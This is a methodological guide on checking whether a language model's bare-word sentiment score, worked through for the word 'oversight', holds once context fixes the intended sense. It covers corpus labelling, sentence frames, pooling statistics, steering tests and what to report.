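A bare-word score is evidence about a concept only if the result holds when the text makes the intended sense clear. The eight steps below check this. The first seven need little more than a set of sentences and the script that produced the bare-word score.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended sense | Choosing a sense afterwards to fit the score |
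| 2. List the word's common senses and phrases, from a corpus and from the model's own continuations | Overlooking a sense that dominates the bare word |
| 3. Score the word in neutral frames that settle the intended sense | Taking everyday usage for a fact about the concept |
| 4. Score it in frames that settle the everyday sense | Using a probe or layer that can't separate the senses |
| 5. Add near-synonyms and control words | Taking a quirk of the word, or sentiment from the frame, for a fact about the concept |
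| 6. Repeat in real sentences | Relying on a result that needs artificial wording |
| 7. Repeat at several layers and in more than one model | Reporting a lucky layer or an unusual model |
| 8. Check behaviour, or steer | Taking an association for a preference |

### Fixing the sense and finding its rivals

For "oversight", the researcher might write down the sense as "people checking what an AI system does, with the power to correct it". A looser definition, such as "oversight as AI safety researchers use it", would make it easy to drop inconvenient sentences later. The researcher should also choose the zero point, the layers and the rule for calling a reversal at this stage, since each can change the sign.

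A sample of 200 corpus sentences shows how people use "oversight". Two readers can label each sentence as "mistake", "supervision" or "unclear" and note recurring phrases such as "due to an oversight" and "oversight committee". The model's default sense may differ from the most common one in the corpus, especially after post-training, so the researcher should also label about 100 of the model's continuations of the bare word. The input used to generate them must match the bare-word test exactly, including capitalisation and any start marker. If 70 of 100 continuations use the mistake sense, the 95 percent confidence interval for that sense's share is about 61 to 79 percent.

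### Writing frames and choosing comparison words

In a left-to-right model, the words that show which meaning is intended have to come before the slot. "The inspectors visit every month. Their job is ___" points to supervision, and "The clerk left out a page. It was an ___" points to a mistake. If "oversight" gets the same score in both kinds of frame, the layer may be too early for the word's representation to reflect the context, or the direction may not capture the difference between the two meanings.

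Testing each sense of a word in only one frame isn't enough. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) made small, meaning-preserving edits to templates, and the measured bias moved in different directions on four language tasks. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had two commercial models rate 500 locations on topics such as the intelligence of the residents, using an original prompt and four rewordings. Its bias results were more reassuring, since neither model looked less biased under the original wording in particular. But when the locations were given as coordinates, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals on intelligence from 10 to 61 percent. Researchers who ask a model for ratings therefore need to report refusals, because the average may cover different items under each wording.

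Control words should have one neutral meaning and fit the same slot, as "bookkeeping" fits "Their job is ___". A few words with a stable sentiment, such as "kindness" and "cruelty", help test the frames. If their signs change between frames as often as the sign of "oversight" does, the frames are probably causing the changes. Near-synonyms help show whether a finding is specific to one word. If "oversight" scores positive while "supervision", "monitoring" and "inspection" all score negative in the same frames, the finding is about the word "oversight" and not about supervision.

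Some words will sound odd in some sentence frames. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, measured this with pseudo-perplexity, which is higher when the words in a sentence are harder for a model to predict from one another. In BERT, it was 1.8 for "She is a considerate person" and 13.8 for "She is a concerned person". They gave less natural sentences less weight. They also included the word "personality" in some templates, partly so that "clean" would refer to a character trait rather than physical cleanliness.

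The valence direction needs its own controls. Radwan and colleagues replaced the content words in their nine emotion stories with nonsense words and kept the grammar. The resulting direction separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of about .52, compared with about .51 for random directions and more than .83 for the original direction. So the original direction depends on the content of the stories, not their sentence structure.

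A probe tested on full sentences could still depend on a few emotional words. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) notes that a probe that separates "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence may only have detected "furious". It provides 480 test items without emotion keywords and reports that probes in six models detected emotion in such items perfectly. This is encouraging, but telling emotional text from neutral text is easier than telling pleasant text from unpleasant text. The probes also performed best in early layers, so cues other than the overall meaning may have helped.

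### Pooling scores over contexts

Ten frames will give ten different scores. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, introduced a way to combine such scores, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). It builds on the word embedding association test, whose effect size compares how pleasant two sets of words are, such as musical instruments ($X$) and weapons ($Y$), using each word's association score $s(w)$:

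$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{SD}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

A word's hidden state changes with the sentence, so $d$ does too. Guo and Caliskan collected sentences containing each word from Reddit comments posted in 2014. They drew one sentence per word at random, computed $d$, and repeated this 10,000 times. To pool the results they used a random-effects model, a method from meta-analysis that allows the true effect to differ from one context to another:

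$$\hat d = \frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \tau^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i}}$$

$V_i$ is the variance within sample $i$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between contexts. To estimate $\tau^2$ from $N$ samples, set $W_i = 1/V_i$ and let $\bar d$ be the average of the effects weighted by $W_i$:

$$Q = \sum_i W_i (d_i - \bar d)^2, \qquad \tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q - (N-1)}{\sum_i W_i - \sum_i W_i^2 / \sum_i W_i}\right)$$

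$Q$ measures how much the effects differ. If they differ no more than the within-sample variance would produce, $\tau^2$ is zero.

The same formulas can pool a word's scores across frames, with the score in each frame replacing $d_i$. Suppose three frames give scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.1. Then every $V_i$ is 0.01 and every $W_i$ is 100, so $Q = 100 \times (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 8$ and $\tau^2 = (8 - 2)/(300 - 100) = 0.03$. The pooled score is 0.4 with a standard error of $\sqrt{1/75} \approx 0.115$. Ignoring the differences between frames would halve the standard error to $\sqrt{1/300} \approx 0.058$. This example uses squared standard errors for $V_i$, as meta-analyses usually do, whereas Guo and Caliskan used the variance of the words' association scores.

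Guo and Caliskan's results show why a pooled score still needs scrutiny. Musical instruments scored as more pleasant than weapons in ELMo (1.56), GPT (1.12) and BERT (0.94), but less pleasant in GPT-2 (−0.27). Guo and Caliskan suggest that the score reversed because some words appear more often in contexts that run against the usual association. A measurement fault seems at least as likely, because they used cosine similarity in GPT-2's top layer, where a few very large values dominate the result.

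The p-values also greatly overstate how certain the results are. One test measured whether the models associate mental illness with "temporary" and physical illness with "permanent". In GPT, the pooled effect was +0.08 with one selection of Reddit sentences and −0.23 with another. Both p-values were below $10^{-28}$, so a researcher with either selection would have been sure of the sign. In GPT-2, the effect on the same test changed from +0.10 to −0.21. Five other results were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000, although the pooled effects differed by less than 0.1.

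A researcher using CEAT on "oversight" would also need to sort the sentences by sense before pooling them. Guo and Caliskan could use random sentences without sorting them because their target words came from psychologists who had picked unambiguous ones.

### Why a thousand sentences can count as two

A large number of samples can obscure how little evidence there is. Guo and Caliskan give the example of a test with four sets of five words, where each word appears in two sentences. Choosing one sentence for each word gives $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible combinations, but all of them are drawn from the same 40 hidden states.

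Frames create the same problem. A script could fill "The ___ agency's job is oversight" with 1,000 industries. The sentences would share almost all their wording, and any sentiment that the wording adds would be in every score. The correlation between two scores from the same frame is

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between sentences within a frame. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for the cost of this correlation, the design effect:

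$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the average number of sentences per frame. Dividing the total number of sentences by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent sentences. If $\rho = 0.5$, 1,000 sentences from one frame have a design effect of 500.5, so they are about as informative as two independent sentences. Spread over ten frames, they are equivalent to about 20, and with one sentence in each of 1,000 frames, to the full 1,000.

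Ignoring this correlation can make standard errors too small in real evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors that ignore groups of related questions with ones that allow for them. Allowing for groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on a maths test with each question translated into several languages. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

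The usual correction for grouped scores works poorly when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups and notes that with 11 to 20, tests meant to have a 5 percent false-positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. Most researchers won't write 50 good frames for one word. They can instead average the scores within each frame, treat each average as one observation, and use a t-distribution, which widens the confidence interval when there are few observations.

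A mixed model can account for variation across both frames and words. Shrestha and colleagues used one to estimate the effect of gender on their scores, with a random offset for each template and each trait word. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a model assumes equal correlation within every group, whereas Miller's formula takes the correlations from the data. If the two methods give very different standard errors, some frames probably produce much more uniform scores than others.

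### Real sentences, more layers and another model

The sixth step requires real sentences that use the intended sense, preferably no more than one from each document. Otherwise a single source can dominate, as the server alerts did in the pager messages. About 50 sentences is a reasonable start. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose that number after pilot tests showed little benefit from more.

A score at "oversight" may include sentiment already present before the word. Houghton and colleagues had a similar problem with words that can be nouns or verbs, because the two uses differ only in the words before them. They trained a map to predict a word's hidden state from the state just before it, then checked how much of their result the map could reproduce. They repeated the check with mismatched words for comparison. The preceding context alone could not explain their result. A simpler first check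 for valence is to score the token just before "oversight" as well. If that token also scores well above its value in other frames, the sentiment may have come from the context.

Choosing the layers with calibration words is safer than choosing them with "oversight" itself. The chosen layers should cover a range, because Schiekiera and colleagues found that the best layer for a short prompt can be far from the best one for averaged sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff report that changing how they obtained the hidden states mattered about as much as changing the model.

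Testing a second model provides only partly independent evidence, because models learn from much of the same text. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, the similarities between words in one model correlated at .74 with the average of the other seven models. Finding the same sign for "oversight" in two models mostly rules out a quirk of one model, but both could have learned the same everyday associations.

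### From scores to behaviour

To claim that a model dislikes supervision, a researcher has to offer it choices. Each choice could be between two jobs that differ only in whether a person reviews the work, described without praising or criticising the reviewer and with the order reversed half the time. A forced choice is likely to be more informative than an open question. In Schiekiera and colleagues' experiments, forced choices matched hidden states better than free association did in 20 of 21 noun categories, with the largest advantage for abstract nouns.

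Steering can test whether the valence at a word affects such choices. The researcher adds the valence direction only at "oversight" and compares the effect with that of adding random directions of the same length. The best layer for reading valence may be the wrong layer for steering. In an independent project on OLMo-3-32B, a direction for "human values" separated held-out examples perfectly at all five layers tested, from layer 16 to layer 48 of 64. Adding that direction while the model generated text worked cleanly at layer 24 but had almost no effect at layers 40 and 48.

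Even a clear steering effect wouldn't show whose valence the representation encodes. Berg and Kaiser say it is unknown whether any valence representation belongs exclusively to the model.

### Abstract and concrete words

No published study has applied all eight steps to a word like "oversight", but several have covered some of them. In 2026 an independent researcher tested whether Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, separates abstract words such as "censorship" from concrete ones such as "limestone", and whether the separation depends on the prompt. The researcher took ten words of each kind and used a sparse autoencoder to split their hidden states into features. Overlap between the two groups was the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either, so a lower overlap means a clearer separation.

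| Input | Overlap between abstract and concrete words |
|---|---|
| Original frames, different for each group | .059 |
| Five kinds of frame, average | .169 |
| Bare words | .154 |
| About 280 Wikipedia sentences | .325 |

The original frames were "A nuance of the debate over ___ is" for abstract words and "One of the components of ___ is" for concrete ones. Using different frames for the two groups made the separation look stronger. With the same frames for both groups, such as "Tell me about ___", the overlap rose to between .17 and .24.

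The two groups remained separate in full prompts, but the features separating them changed. The researcher measured how strongly each feature favoured one group, first with bare words and then in full prompts, and the two sets of values correlated at only .211. The correlation was .080 for single-token words, which included ambiguous ones such as "trunk" and "justice", and .384 for words split into several tokens, which tended to be more specific. This fits the idea that measuring an ambiguous word in isolation poorly predicts the results for that word in context, although ten words per group is a very small sample.

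The Wikipedia result, an overlap of .325, is weaker than it first appears. In an earlier experiment with controlled prompts, the same researcher found lower overlaps, .28 to .29, for distinctions described as weak, including positive versus negative. Real sentences activate many more features of all kinds, so a fair test would also measure the overlap between two random groups of words in the same sentences.

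Testing "oversight" requires looking at more than the overall result, because two tests can both measure a word as negative while relying on different parts of the hidden state.

### The flip test

*Negative Before Positive* kept the topic fixed and changed only whether the news was good or bad. One set of prompts read "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected", and a neutral version about receiving an email from the program. The paper used 100 such sets with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It scored each prompt by how likely the model was to continue with words such as "congratulations" rather than words such as "sorry":

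$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\log p_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N}\log p_j$$

$P$ and $N$ are the two lists of words. A set counts as a flip if the good-news version scores above the neutral version and the bad-news version scores below it. The flip rates were 69 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, 80 percent for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 85 percent for Qwen2.5 3B.

The paper compares these rates with 50 percent, the baseline it uses for a model that responds only to the topic. That baseline is too high. A flip needs two correct signs, so random guessing would produce a flip 25 percent of the time. A model that responded only to the topic would give good and bad news about it the same score, so it would never produce a flip.

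The flip rates add little to the sign accuracies the paper already reported. Llama had the correct sign for 79 percent of the good news and 88 percent of the bad. If the errors were independent, both signs would be correct $0.79 \times 0.88 \approx 70$ percent of the time. The same calculation gives 79 and 85 percent for the two Qwen models, which nearly match the observed rates.

The test rules out the topic as an explanation, but not the usual sentiment of individual words. "Accepted" is pleasant and "rejected" is unpleasant, so a model could pass by reacting to those words alone. A stricter test for "oversight" would keep the word and its sense fixed and change the event before it, as in "The leak stopped after a year of oversight" and "The leak spread after a year of oversight". The difference between the two scores would show how much of the score comes from the event.

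### Replacing "not" with a nonsense marker

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether a probe responds to the meaning of a sentence or to its surface. Their starting point was Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction that tracks whether a model treats a statement as true, without using labels. It adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to about 1, with one of them close to zero:

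$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Their extension, Polarity-Aware CCS, checks whether the probe treats opposite statements as opposites. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups. Some pairs were worded differently, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Others differed only by the word "not". In a control set, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removed the contradiction but kept the rest of the sentence.

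One of their two measures is the contradiction index. With $p$ for the safe statement and $\bar p$ for the harmful one,

$$\text{CI} = p^+ \bar p^+ + p^- \bar p^-$$

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the safe statement gets 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", and the harmful one gets 0.14 and 0.86, the index is $0.92 \times 0.14 + 0.08 \times 0.86 \approx 0.20$. The other measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting its opposite.

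Of the 16 models tested, those with at least 2 billion parameters gave the clearest results. Switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed the contradiction index by an average of .073 and polar consistency by .030. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by .322 and .274. Both measures therefore changed much more when meaning was lost than when only the wording changed.

This comparison includes only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5 percent accuracy, which was about half the layers in the larger models. Part of the change may also occur because a sentence containing "ttt" is strange input. Sadiekh and colleagues tried other meaningless strings, and the results became more consistent as models grew.

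The same method can test the effect of a word's sense. In "The inspectors visit every month. Their job is oversight", a researcher can replace "inspectors" and "visit" with a nonsense string. If the score for "oversight" doesn't change, those words weren't responsible for it.

### "Oversight" from start to finish

This example uses invented figures. A researcher finds that "oversight" alone scores −0.30 and wants to know whether the score holds when the word means supervision of AI systems. The researcher writes down that sense, labels 100 continuations of the bare word, and finds that 68 use the mistake sense. The researcher then tests the word in ten frames for each sense, measuring its scores relative to control words in the same frames.

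| Test | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Oversight" alone | −0.30 | −0.42 to −0.18 |
| "Oversight" in supervision frames | +0.40 | +0.25 to +0.55 |
| "Oversight" in mistake frames | −0.60 | −0.75 to −0.45 |
| Synonyms of supervision, in supervision frames | +0.35 | +0.20 to +0.50 |

The interval for the supervision frames comes from the ten frame averages, which have a standard deviation of 0.21. The standard error of their mean is $0.21/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.066$. Multiplying this by 2.26, the critical value of the t-distribution for ten observations, gives ±0.15. If word scores in general have a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect size is $0.40/0.5 = 0.8$, which is large.

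The results for the mistake frames confirm that the probe can distinguish the senses at this layer. The synonyms score about the same as "oversight", so the positive result isn't limited to one word. The score for the bare word also fits the simple averaging model, which gives −0.30 when the mistake sense has a 70 percent share. That share is close to the 68 percent found in the continuations.

In 50 real sentences about supervising AI systems, "oversight" scores +0.30 (+0.12 to +0.48), while the token before it scores close to zero. The score stays positive throughout the middle third of the layers, and in a second model it is +0.25 (+0.08 to +0.42). Finally, the researcher offers the model 100 pairs of jobs, each with one job that has a human reviewer and one that doesn't. The model picks the reviewed job 52 times (interval about 42 to 62 percent).

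The sentiment reverses in context, since the interval for the bare word lies entirely below zero and the interval for the supervision frames lies entirely above it. The researcher can report that "oversight" scores negative alone because of the mistake sense, and positive when it means supervision. The job choices show no clear preference, so the positive score doesn't support a claim that the model likes being supervised.

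If the ten supervision frames still averaged +0.40 but had a standard deviation of 0.60 instead of 0.21, the interval would be −0.03 to +0.83, and the sign in context would be undetermined. If frame scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of frames like these would give a negative score, compared with 3 percent before. Context would still have raised the score, since the interval for the shift from −0.30 would be about +0.25 to +1.15.

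The researcher should fix the number of frames in advance, because adding frames until the interval excludes zero produces too many false reversals. With 12 frames and the same average and spread, the interval would run from +0.02 to +0.78. Comparing the positive and negative frames would be more useful than adding frames. Supervision may appear as protection in some and as interference in others, in which case a single average doesn't describe the word well.

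### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see how much the result depends on choices that could have gone differently. A report therefore needs:

- the intended sense, the other common senses, and their shares in the corpus and in the model's continuations
- every frame, control word and near-synonym in full, including any that the researcher dropped
- the bare score and the scores in context, with intervals, the effect size and the spread between frames
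- the number of frames as well as the number of sentences
- the model version, layers, token position, start marker and zero point, and how the researcher built and checked the valence direction
- the number of words, layers and settings tried before choosing the published example
- the results of any behavioural or steering test, including null results

### When a bare-word test is enough

Words with one dominant sense need less testing because their other senses can barely change the score. Under the simple averaging model, the error is the unintended sense's share multiplied by the difference between the two senses' scores. For "oversight" in the example, the error is $0.7 \times 1.0 = 0.7$, which is enough to change the sign. If the unintended share were 5 percent, the error would be 0.05. "Earthquake" and "kindness" probably have little error of this kind, though a sentence can still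 change how people evaluate what they name.

A bare-word test is the right choice when the question is about the isolated word, such as when a researcher compares a model with human ratings of isolated words. It can also serve as a first screen of a long list, if the researcher treats the results as candidates for testing in context. For a specialist term with a common everyday meaning, labelling 100 continuations takes perhaps an hour and usually shows whether the full procedure is necessary.
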